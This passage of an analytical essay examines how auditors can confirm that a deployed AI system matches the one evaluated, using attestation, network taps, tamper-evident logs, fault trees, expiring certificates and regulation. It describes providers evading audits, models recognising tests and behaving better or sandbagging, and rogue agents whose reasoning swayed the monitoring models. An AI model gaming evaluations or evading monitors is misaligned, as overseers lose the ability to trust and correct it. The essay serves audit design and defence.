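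Software outside the TEE hashes the submitted file, removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version. The model then scores the cleaned text inside the TEE. Before the result leaves, the TEE signs a bundle containing both hashes, a hash of the full prompt, the scores, the measurement of the model and rules, and a timestamp from an outside authority. The bundle goes into a log like those of Certificate Transparency. The agency also records the hashes of its approved model, rules and prompt template in a public log, so it cannot later change what counted as the correct configuration.

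With the bundle, the appeals board can confirm that the declared model scored the application and that nobody altered the scores afterwards. But the cleaning takes place outside the TEE, and Bicakci acknowledges that someone who compromised the logging there could suppress part of an application. Because the bundle leaves the TEE before it enters the log, an agency could also score an application twice and log only the result it preferred. The TEE could prevent this by withholding the scores until it receives an inclusion proof.

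An AI evaluation could use the same kind of record, with the auditor's questions in place of the application. But a provider that could forge attestations, as Chuang and colleagues did, could sign bundles for evaluations that never took place.

### Recording traffic on the network

An auditor who doesn't trust any chip in the provider's servers could record what passes through the cables. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes this for a treaty between rival states that each expect the other to cheat if it can do so unnoticed. The proposal is a working draft, and no one has yet built the whole system.

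An optical splitter copies the light in the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside. A simple device called a network tap hashes the copied traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting their contents. Only the hashes leave the building. The provider keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a list that matches the hashes to requests and answers.

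Later, the inspecting side picks hashes at random, and the provider must load the corresponding traffic into an isolated set of computers on its own premises. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the provider fails the check. Otherwise, computers belonging to each side re-run the model on the recorded input, compare the result with the recorded output, and check whether the work followed the rules. The computers release a verdict only if both sides' results agree. The hashes and traffic remain in storage, so inspectors can recheck old records with better software, and a cheater has to fool those future checks too.

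The provider also needs protection, because the inspectors' tap could leak its secrets. A second splitter gives the provider a copy of everything the tap sends, and the provider recomputes the hashes to confirm the tap is sending nothing else. The provider's equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in the timing or properties of the light. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the retransmitted hashes match the ones their tap sent.

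Each side therefore has to trust its own chips but not the other side's. Both have to trust the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which contain no computing parts and are easier to inspect. They also need guards and sensors to detect rewiring. Cankaya considers this more realistic than building a chip that two rival states both trust, because in three decades arms-control researchers have failed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than very simple chips.

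The record is complete only if the servers have no other connection to the outside. Ideally, inspectors could recompute all outgoing traffic from the incoming traffic. But much of the traffic has nothing to do with running a model, and Cankaya asks engineers how feasible recomputation is. A mismatch between the recomputed and actual traffic could also come from a software fault or a bit flip. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, or a cheater could blame every one on a malfunction.

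| Where the recording happens | What the auditor still trusts | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's ordinary software | The provider, its staff and its security | Anything the provider or an intruder leaves out |
| TEE | The chip maker, the measured program and whoever controls the building | Requests sent to other machines, and records dropped after they leave the TEE |
| Network cable | Inspectors, guards and the auditor's own devices | Traffic from untapped servers or over a hidden link |
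| Customers' devices, through signed receipts | Customers who keep and check their receipts | Internal use, and requests whose receipts nobody checks |

A public log of measurements, enforced by users' software, is probably enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a commercial provider quietly changed its filter, and it would cost far less than network taps. Taps make more sense where inspectors must rule out secret work on the same servers.

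### Privacy and deleted evidence

A complete log of requests contains everything customers wrote, which may include medical details or trade secrets. Some customers therefore sign zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. This protects them from leaks and from curious employees, but investigators cannot count the harmful answers those customers received. Misuse is also harder to notice, because a filter that sees one message at a time may miss a series of requests that are dangerous only in combination.

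Limited retention can have a similar effect. If the invented provider deletes requests after 30 days and the complaint arrives on 20 May, investigators can examine requests from 20 April onwards, but not those from the new filter's first 19 days.

A Merkle tree lets a provider delete an entry's text but keep its hash, without invalidating any other proofs. A customer who saved a harmful answer could still prove that it matches the log, but nobody could use the remaining hashes to find other harmful answers. The software should also add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short message, hash it and check for a match.

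### Monitoring with a verifiable scope

A 2026 proposal would keep the conversations but restrict what anyone can ask about them. It addresses a problem with ordinary monitoring, where a model compares conversations with a written description of what to flag. Customers cannot see the description, and the same software can look for bioweapons or for political opinions.

Under the proposal, the customer and the provider first sign a plan that states which questions the monitor may ask and what form the answers may take. A TEE then generates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation. The provider encrypts each conversation with that key and stores only the encrypted copy, which it cannot read. To check something, the provider sends the plan, the encrypted conversations and its question to the TEE. A program inside the TEE rejects any question outside the plan. For a permitted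 question, the program decrypts the conversations, has an open-weight model examine them, and releases only the agreed output.

The output can be a single yes or no, so each run leaks at most one bit. Limiting the total leak also requires a cap on runs, since a provider that could ask a thousand questions a day could learn a thousand bits.

The monitor will sometimes flag harmless conversations, so the flagged party can appeal by supplying more context or proposing a second question for the TEE to answer. The TEE records appeals and rejected questions in a public append-only log, so repeated attempts to find a wording that gets past the monitor would be visible there. Either party could still practise deceiving an open-weight model on its own copy. To make this harder, the plan can list several models and have the TEE choose one at random.

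A prototype runs sample plans from start to finish in a real trusted execution environment (TEE). In one plan, a company may learn only what share of a user's chats concern work, and the TEE releases counts only for groups of at least three. The prototype is not yet secure, because anyone can log in as both parties and see each side's data. No determined attacker has tested it either.

Customers would also have to trust the provider to encrypt every conversation and keep no other copy, because its servers handle the text before encryption. The TEE can prove that an agreed check ran, but not that the provider runs no other monitoring elsewhere. For recurring audits, the proposal is for an auditor with inside access to set up the checks and return periodically to confirm that they are still connected to the live system. The private key works only with one verified program on one chip, so a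 broken chip or a software update could make old conversations unreadable unless the design includes a safe way to transfer the key.

### Access to the records

Auditors may not have access to evidence that still exists. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days in total. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI set the terms and limited the researchers to one week of activity from an episode that lasted two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’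 behavior*.

METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even with complete transcripts, investigators may have to rely on AI to read them. Wijk told The Indian Express that the models doing this work were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning.

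Restrictions on publication affect everyone else who relies on an investigation. In the August report, the researchers could state that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. In the later review of OpenAI's monitoring, the company received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions.

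A Merkle log could make some restrictions on access easier to detect. If a company logged its transcripts as agents produced them, and outside witnesses signed the roots, investigators who received 10,000 transcripts could check that each was unaltered. If the signed root covered 50,000 entries, they would also know the company had withheld 40,000.

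## How a failure at each handoff changes what the evaluation still shows

An auditor can learn from logs that a provider replaced a filter or withheld transcripts, but not how this affects a result the auditor has already published. Some faults invalidate the result, some limit it to certain users or dates, and others leave it intact.

### Four steps from a fault to a verdict

An auditor can work out the effect of a fault in four steps:

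1. State the claim, with the system, the users, the period and the number it covers.
2. List the components that the claim needs.
3. Suppose that each component fails in turn, and work out what would change.
4. Classify what remains of the claim.

The first step matters because one test can support several claims. In the invented example, the auditor might publish three:

- The bare model complies with 10% of harmful requests (the bare-model claim).
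- The served system complies with less than 2% of them on average (the average claim).
- No customer faces a rate above 2% (the worst-case claim).

A useful source for the second step is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which considers how one state could check another's use of AI chips. The paper distinguishes between a state declaring its work falsely, truthfully declaring work that breaks the rules, and leaving work out of its declaration. An auditor's list can go wrong in the same ways. For example, a provider could describe its main service accurately but forget to mention a second route to the model.

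The third step requires precise descriptions of failures. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) tells engineers to state exactly what fails and under which conditions, however long the sentence gets. For example, "the filter fails" is too vague to classify, but an auditor who reads "the filter has not run on requests from the mobile app since 1 April" knows which users and dates to exclude.

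The fourth step has four possible outcomes:

- **Holds.** The failure changes nothing that the claim needs.
- **Narrower.** The claim holds for a part that the auditor can name, such as one snapshot or route.
- **Unknown.** The number may still be right, but the old test no longer shows it, so someone has to test again.
- **Void.** The failure removes the evidence even for the tested system, or shows that the claim is false.

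Ristea and Mavroudis describe a simpler rule for a regulator who has certified a system. The certificate remains valid if the current system is the certified one, and a different system needs a new certificate. If nobody can tell whether the system is the same, the question is undecidable. The four outcomes also depend on what changed and what was claimed. For example, adding a filter makes the served system a different one, but a claim about the bare model still holds.

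### A filter missing on 5% of traffic

Suppose that the provider launches a mobile app and forgets to connect it to the filter. The app carries 5% of all traffic, and its users send the same mix of requests as everyone else. The filtered routes still have a compliance rate of 1%, and the app has the bare model's 10%:

average rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

The average claim holds because 1.45% is below 2%. If *u* is the unfiltered share of traffic, the average is 1% plus 9*u* percentage points, so the claim fails once *u* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. The worst-case claim fails from the day the app launches, because anyone who chooses the app faces 10%. The bare-model claim is unaffected because it doesn't involve the filter.

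The average-case claim is more fragile than this calculation suggests. People who want harmful answers have a reason to switch to the app once they hear about it. If half of all harmful requests went through the app, the compliance rate would be 5.5%, even if the app still carried only about 5% of total traffic. An average-case claim can hold while nobody exploits a gap in the filter, then fail once people do, even if the provider changes nothing else.

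The auditor's choice of test determines whether anyone finds the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.45%, the auditor would need about 9,400 requests in each of two tests, one before the app's launch and one after. Testing each route separately takes far fewer requests. If the auditor sent 100 requests through each route and flagged any route that gave four or more harmful answers, they would catch an unfiltered route 99% of the time and wrongly flag a filtered one about 2% of the time. But this works only for routes the auditor knows about.

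Connecting the app to the filter does not restore the original worst-case claim. After confirming that every other route has the filter, the auditor could make a narrower claim that covers only the period from the day of the repair onward.

### One failure at each handoff

The table applies the procedure to every link in the chain. Each row assumes that one link fails and everything else works. The outcomes apply to requests users send after the failure.

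| Failure | Bare model complies with 10% | Served system stays below 2% on average | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider supplies a variant that it never releases | Narrower: the variant only | Unknown | Only if someone also tests the released model |
| Grader miscounts harmful answers | Void until someone regrades the transcripts | Void until someone regrades the transcripts | Yes, if people check enough verdicts |
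| Model recognises the test and behaves better | Narrower: requests that it takes for a test | Unknown | Possibly not, even with the full chain of thought |
| Provider points the model's name to a new snapshot | Narrower: the old snapshot | Unknown | Yes, if the provider announces the move |
| Host rounds the weights to 4 bits | Narrower: the tested precision | Unknown | Usually, if the auditor has a copy of the weights and checks |
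| Inference software corrupts some answers | Holds for sound software | Narrower: answers from unaffected servers | Often late, through users' complaints |
| Employee edits the system prompt | Holds | Unknown | Soon if the effect is conspicuous, perhaps never if it is subtle |
| Filter misses 5% of traffic | Holds | Holds, at 1.45% | Only if someone tests the affected route |
| Provider forges an attestation | Holds | Unknown | Probably not |
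| Thief copies the auditor's signing key | Holds if the auditor's own records confirm the report | Holds if the auditor's own records confirm the report | Perhaps months later |
| Provider leaves a new filter out of its log | Holds | Unknown | Only if another record exposes the gap |
| Nobody retests after an announced change of filter | Holds | Unknown | Yes, but readers may go on citing the old figure |

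Only the grading error voids both claims, because it affects the measurement, but an auditor who has kept the transcripts can regrade them without the provider's help. Most failures after the test leave the auditor unable to tell whether the average claim still holds. The new snapshot might comply with 0.5% of harmful requests or with 8%, and the old result doesn't show which.

The outcomes depend on how the auditor ran and reported the test. If the test ran on secure hardware the provider controlled, a forged attestation could also void the bare-model claim, since the auditor might have tested some other model. If the report named the exact snapshot instead of "Model X", its bare-model claim would still hold fully after the provider moved that name to another snapshot.

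In almost every row, the failure weakens a worst-case claim more than a claim about the average. Corrupted answers on one server in a hundred barely change an average, but the customers who reach that server may face a rate above 2%. The auditor would then have to treat the worst-case claim as unknown for those customers, and as void if a test confirmed the higher rate.

### Fault trees and cut sets

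Engineers call a table of this kind a failure mode and effects analysis. It starts from single failures and follows each to its consequences, so it can miss harm that needs two failures at once. NASA warns against joining such tables to find these combinations, because they do not record how the causes relate to one another. A fault tree does record these relationships. The analyst starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards one immediate cause at a time. An OR gate means any one of several causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur.

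Suppose that the provider in the invented example attaches a signed receipt to every answer, stating which filter ran, and also keeps a signed log of deployment changes. The auditor checks both. The provider uses the same key to sign receipts and log entries, so anyone who misuses that key can forge both. The top event is that the filter is missing and neither check reveals it. Its possible causes are:

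- F: the filter is missing.
- R: the receipt check fails for a reason of its own, such as a bug.
- L: the log check fails for a reason of its own.
- K: someone misuses the shared key.

top event = F AND (R OR K) AND (L OR K)

A cut set is a group of failures that together produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any one failure would prevent that event. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {F, K} and {F, R, L}. The first deserves attention before the second because, even though the auditor runs two checks, it needs only one failure besides the missing filter.

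Probabilities show how much the shared key costs. Let R and L each have a 4% chance and K a 1% chance, and let the three be independent. If the filter is missing, the chance that nobody finds out is:

- with one check: 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 4.96%
- with two checks and separate keys: 4.96% × 4.96% ≈ 0.25%
- with two checks and one key: 1% + 99% × 4% × 4% ≈ 1.16%

With separate keys, the second check makes an unnoticed fault about 20 times less likely. With a shared key, it makes one only about four times less likely, so the two checks together are equivalent to about one and a half independent checks. An auditor who listed the shared key twice, as "receipt key" and "log key", would wrongly calculate the chance of an unnoticed fault as 0.25%. NASA warns that listing one event under two names makes a single failure look like a double one.

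A less reliable check can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the auditor replaces the log check with surprise tests that fail to detect a missing filter 20% of the time but do not depend on the key. The chance that both checks miss it is 4.96% × 20%, or about 0.99%, which is lower than 1.16%. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that AI safety researchers should often prefer a method with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing methods.

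In their example, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincide. Real safeguards fall somewhere in between, and even a small shared weakness can cause most of the joint failures. In a NASA example, three backup components each fail once in a thousand uses. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion uses. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a manufacturing flaw, all three fail together once in 100,000 uses.

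### What two checks can share

Checks can share more than a signing key. If a key server and customers' devices both accept attestations from the same chip maker, one forged attestation defeats both. Two auditors who read the same log will both miss any change the provider left out of it. More auditors won't help unless one of them uses a different source.

Automated graders may share blind spots because their developers trained them in similar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that AI models write, defend and test, and argues that when one model introduces a flaw, the others may overlook it. It cites evidence from many pairs of models that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Using a second model from the same developer to check the first therefore adds less assurance than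 using an independent grader would.

Checks that rely on people can avoid some of these shared weaknesses. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in the AI chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An employee can report that the filter is off without relying on the chip maker's key or the provider's log. But nobody knows how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company.

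### Six links that must all hold

The average claim also needs several links to hold at once. Suppose it needs six: the right model, the right format, sound software, the tested system prompt, a working filter and correct routing. If each has a 98% chance of holding and the links fail independently, the chance that all six hold is:

0.98⁶ ≈ 88.6%

Even without independence, the chance that all six links hold must be between 88% and 98%. It is 88% when no two links ever fail at the same time, because the six 2% chances of failure then add up to 12%. It is 98% when all six always fail together. Dependence between necessary links can therefore help the claim, because one failure already breaks it and simultaneous failures do no further damage. The shared key in the fault tree hurt the claim because backups are useful only if they fail at different times.

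*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies both calculations to a structured argument that an AI system is safe to release. One part of the argument, on whether a company could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the system offline within seven days, rests on seven judgements. To reach 95% confidence in that part, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each judgement, whether it multiplies the chances or adds up the doubts. With one set of lower estimates, multiplying the chances gave 20% confidence and adding up the doubts gave zero.

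Such low figures partly reflect the method. A company that splits a vague judgement into several well-supported ones may end up with a lower total, even though its argument has improved. The method's developers recommend using it to compare arguments and find weak points, and attach little significance to the absolute numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites an interview study in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

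### When one company controls several links

The range from 88% to 98% holds for any dependence between the links, but only if each link is 98% reliable. If the provider controls all six, that figure may be wrong for all of them at once. Suppose the 98% comes from records of accidental faults, and there is also a 5% chance that the provider has decided to deceive the auditor. The claim then has at most a 95% × 88.6%, or about 84%, chance of holding if the accidental faults are independent. This is below the supposed minimum of 88% because each link is less reliable than the auditor thought.

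The provider may also have supplied the evidence for each 98% figure. Six reassuring reports from one company are weaker evidence than six from separate companies, because one decision at that company could make all six false. A seventh internal check would not remove the 5% risk if the same managers controlled it.

Deliberate cheating also makes the lowest detection rate matter more than the average. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will cheat where detection is least likely, so a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Suppose an auditor would catch a substitution 90% of the time at each of five links but only 20% at the sixth. The average is 78%, but a provider that knows these figures will choose the sixth link and face a 20% chance of being caught. This assumes that cheating at the sixth link is practical and gives the provider what it wants.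 It also ignores the option of spreading small violations over several links.

Two providers may run their own data centres but still be partly under the control of the same chip maker, because their chips start only with system software it has approved. This shared control is less visible than shared ownership. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who does not trust the chip maker might be able to take over approving the software by revoking the old keys. The verifier itself would then have to be trusted.

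### What three auditors must trust

A fault tree can also show what is enough to keep a claim safe. Engineers look for a minimal path set, a smallest group of components that prevents the top event if they all work. For an auditor, this is the minimum trusted set, and it depends on the claim and the auditor's access. The table compares three auditors who all want to make the average claim about the served system.

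| Auditor's access | What the auditor must trust | What the auditor can check instead | Who could mislead the auditor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | The auditor's tests and graders, and the provider for everything from the weights to the equal treatment of accounts | Whether the answers to its own account have changed noticeably | The provider |
| API and a trusted copy of the weights | The tests and graders, the copy and its software, and the provider for the prompt, filter and equal treatment | Whether the sampled answers fit the evaluated weights and format | The provider, by treating the auditor's requests differently |
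| Attested serving | The tests and graders, the chip maker, the building's guards, the expected measurements, and whoever inspected the measured program | Whether the server loaded the tested package | The chip maker, or a provider that controls the building and can forge attestations |

The auditor with only API access depends on one company for almost everything, but can make cheating harder. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the test questions into a public set, which lets others repeat the check, and a private set that the auditor changes over time. If a provider has adjusted its system to pass the public questions, the answers to those will look the same as before while the answers to the private questions change. This defence fails if the provider can recognise the auditor's account. Unless the provider's other customers also run the tests, the auditor can say little about the answers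 those customers receive.

A trusted copy of the weights removes more assumptions from the bare-model claim than from the average claim. To test the bare-model claim, the auditor can run the copy on its own machines, so the provider's prompt, filter and routing don't affect the result. For the average claim, the auditor still needs evidence about the filter, which a copy of the weights doesn't provide.

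If a model changes between the test and its release, a hash can show only that the two files differ. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-resistant records of a model's development that could show whether one model derives from another with only a few changes. Such a record would help an auditor decide which results to repeat first. It could not show that a small change had a small effect; the 4-bit copies, for example, had altered refusal rates.

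With attested serving, the auditor relies less on the provider's staff and more on the chip maker. This auditor must trust more components than the other two, but the arrangement can be safer because the provider may need another party's help to cheat. Ristea and Mavroudis acknowledge that this advantage disappears if the provider controls the whole attestation system. They recommend attestation for important regulatory decisions and continuous outside testing to detect ordinary changes.

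If the auditor uses both attestation and surprise tests, a provider that wanted to hide a missing filter would have to forge the attestation and also recognise the auditor's account to pass the tests, and doing one does not help with the other. All three arrangements rely on the auditor's own graders, so none of them protects the claim from a faulty grader.

### When the evaluation itself is weak

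Critics could object that this analysis is more precise than auditors' tests can support. In the invented example, a missing filter on 5% of traffic raised the average by 0.45 percentage points. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers had a larger effect, raising the measured rate from 1% to 1.8%, and when the model recognised most test requests, the test failed to reveal a true rate of 5%. An auditor whose tests have errors of that size gains little from knowing the exact version of the serving software.

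Scher and Thiergart give the objection some support. They regard secure evaluation, including proof that the tested model is the deployed one, as a set of mostly narrow technical problems, but see making evaluations measure the right thing as a complex, long-term scientific task. Evaluators may overlook whole categories of risk or fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and the model may perform badly on purpose or because its developer made it do so. Perfect attestation would then show users that their model is the one that was tested, but the test result would mean little.

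NASA reports that analysts more often make fault trees too deep than too shallow, and its handbook warns of "too much detail, too much uncertainty". A valve has over a hundred parts, but an analyst usually lacks failure data for each one and gains nothing by listing them. However, NASA also tells analysts to go deep enough to find dependencies between components. Similarly, an auditor can treat the serving software as one component, but should still note that the receipts and the log use the same key.

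The links matter even when the tests are weak, because a broken link can cause a larger error than a poor test. If the filter disappears from every route, the rate rises from 1% to 10%, a larger change than either the grading error or the effect of test recognition in the example. A better test of the March system would not reveal this increase.

Evaluators also need the links in order to improve their tests. They learn little from a different result on a new test if they cannot tell whether the model also changed, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

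The objection does show that the auditor must decide which checks to do first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends starting with the doubts that are most likely to prove justified, take the least work to settle and would change most of the argument. In the invented example, the auditor should first have people regrade a sample of the answers and send 100 requests through each known route. Both checks take little work and could change the reported rate severalfold. Recording the snapshot's name and the test date takes minutes. Defending against a forged attestation takes much more work, so it can wait unless the provider has a strong motive to cheat or a wrong result could do serious harm.

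## Who decides that an evaluation has lapsed

When the provider in the invented example replaces its filter on 1 April, someone has to notice the change, judge whether it affects the 1% result, and arrange another test. The provider usually does all three. It knows about the change first, but it also has the most to lose from a worse result.

### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

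| Trigger | What sets it off | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves past a threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety questions change significantly, or the system gains a dangerous capability | A full new evaluation |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold while the model's name stays the same | An update to the documentation |
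| Component | Someone modifies the system prompt, filter, document retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing budget for each answer | A logged disclosure within a fixed time |

The component trigger would cover the new filter even if nobody had measured its effect, but it relies on the provider to report the change. Customers could detect drift themselves by sending the same prompts every week and comparing, for example, how often the answers follow a requested format, but they would have to trust the provider to treat their accounts like everyone else's. The capability trigger relies on whoever runs the tests, and an auditor may need the provider's permission to switch off the filters.

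A duty to report changes does not help when the provider has not noticed the problem. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company then revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. An honest provider could have followed a reporting rule throughout those months and reported nothing. Testing the classifier every three months would have given at least three chances to find the gap.

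Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, because setting them requires deciding which behaviours matter. The size of the test also limits how strict a threshold can be. Suppose a rule required a new evaluation whenever the compliance rate rose from 1% to 2%. Repeating the auditor's 1,000 requests would detect that rise less than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor would need about 2,300 requests before the change and as many after it.

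A threshold can also miss a series of small changes. If ten updates each raised the rate by 0.3 percentage points, it would climb from 1% to 4%, yet no single update would cross a one-point threshold. To catch this, the rule has to compare each new version with the one the auditor evaluated rather than with the version just before it.

Abraham and Bucknall concede that providers could game any fixed threshold by tuning a system to the reference questions while its behaviour on other questions changes. For example, a new filter might block every request in the auditor's published set but miss the same requests when they are reworded. Keeping the questions secret or changing them, as Ristea and Mavroudis also recommend, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

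### Certificates that expire

Brundage and colleagues instead propose that the audit result itself lapse when its assumptions fail. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system, and define which changes are material. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. A simpler version gives the certificate an expiry date.

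Other industries have similar rules. An aviation company must apply for an amended certificate if changes in its organisation or activities mean it no longer meets the requirements. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may change far more often than aircraft firms do, and that AI auditors have no agreed measure of materiality like the one in financial accounting.

Auditors would also check the parts that change faster more often. They would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the API's behaviour automatically.

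A certificate can be trusted further when the auditor has more access, and access increases over the four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access added at this level | Evidence that users get the audited system | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off | Mainly the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
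| 2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of past incidents, interviews across departments | Statistical comparison of the audited and deployed models | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models and training data, and the right to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring, with certificates that downgrade automatically | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, and inspections at short notice | Hardware attestation, checked by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

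They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

Automatic downgrading appears only at the third level, which Brundage and colleagues thought might be ready by early 2027 with enough investment. An expiry date, by contrast, needs no new technology. If a certificate lasts 90 days and an unreported change is equally likely on any day, customers rely on an outdated result for an average of 45 days before the next test, which is a long time for a missing filter but much shorter than eleven months.

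METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It dates its findings by covering only 16 February to 16 March, so a reader in May can see that the evidence ends in March without anyone having to report a change. In a later progress report, METR (2026) describes repeated assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual single assessment at a model's release. Such assessments can also cover models that a company uses only internally.

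### The case against retesting every change

Retesting after every change would cost a lot and take too long. In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code and reversed all three, which makes six changes in under seven weeks. Auditing all six at the first level would have cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million. One of the changes, which added length limits to the system prompt, lasted four days, so Anthropic would have withdrawn it before an auditor could finish.

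Delay can also make users less safe. OpenAI reversed its flattering GPT-4o update within four days. If it had needed a new audit first, users would have had the faulty version for several more weeks. An audit requirement would also delay repairs to a filter that attackers have learned to evade. Frequent retesting might also discourage a provider from making small improvements, since each one could put a good result at risk.

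These are strong reasons against requiring approval before every change, but they do not justify keeping changes secret. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger requires only disclosure, so a provider could install an urgent fix and report it afterwards. Customers would then know that the new filter is untested and that the old 1% result might no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues likewise want companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes, and they caution auditors against overreacting.

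A retest can also be much smaller than an audit. After a filter change, an auditor could start with the quick check of 100 requests per route and test further only if the answers looked worse. The provider could run this check itself within hours, but customers would then have to trust the provider's count.

### What the law and the White House accord cover

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date and to evaluate models that pose systemic risks. Abraham and Bucknall noted that such rules leave "material" changes largely undefined. European Commission guidelines do set one numerical threshold, under which a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a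 system prompt or replacing a filter takes almost no computing power, so neither could reach that threshold.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, covers more. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. This could happen if the model gets new tools, uses more computing power for each answer or becomes part of a different product. A weaker filter should count too if the company's case relied on the old one. Companies must also usually update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The company judges whether its own case still holds, and sends the full report to the Commission's AI Office.

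California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One company could therefore count changes to filters while another counts only changes to the weights. An auditor can at least read a company's criteria and point out when the company fails to follow them.

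On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

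Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

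The auditors will assess whether the companies' controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. A safety filter is one such control, so the accord covers filters more directly than SB 53 does. But its published terms don't require a new assessment when a company changes a filter. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so it leaves open who the auditors will be and how they will test. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

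| Rule | Binding | What calls for a new report or assessment | Does it reach prompts, filters and serving software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Yes | No clear trigger for later changes | Not clearly |
| EU code of practice | No | The company has reason to doubt its own case for accepting the risks | Yes, if the change weakens that case |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A new or substantially modified model | Only if the company's criteria include them |
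| White House accord | No | None stated | Filters and monitoring, as controls |

None of these rules clearly covers an update to the serving software that nobody expects to affect safety, such as Anthropic's compiler change in August 2025. A company cannot report an effect it does not know about, so an auditor still needs regular tests of the live system.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in December 2026. Evaluators with access to deployment records could see a change without waiting for the company to announce it. They would still have to know which of the many daily changes to examine.

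### Permission to test

An outsider who suspects an unreported change may not be allowed to look for it. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict customers from using their services to develop or support competing products, and the wording may be broad enough to cover some tests. Cohere also had the highest percentage score for disclosure of the nine, so a company can publish a lot about its models while forbidding customers to check it.

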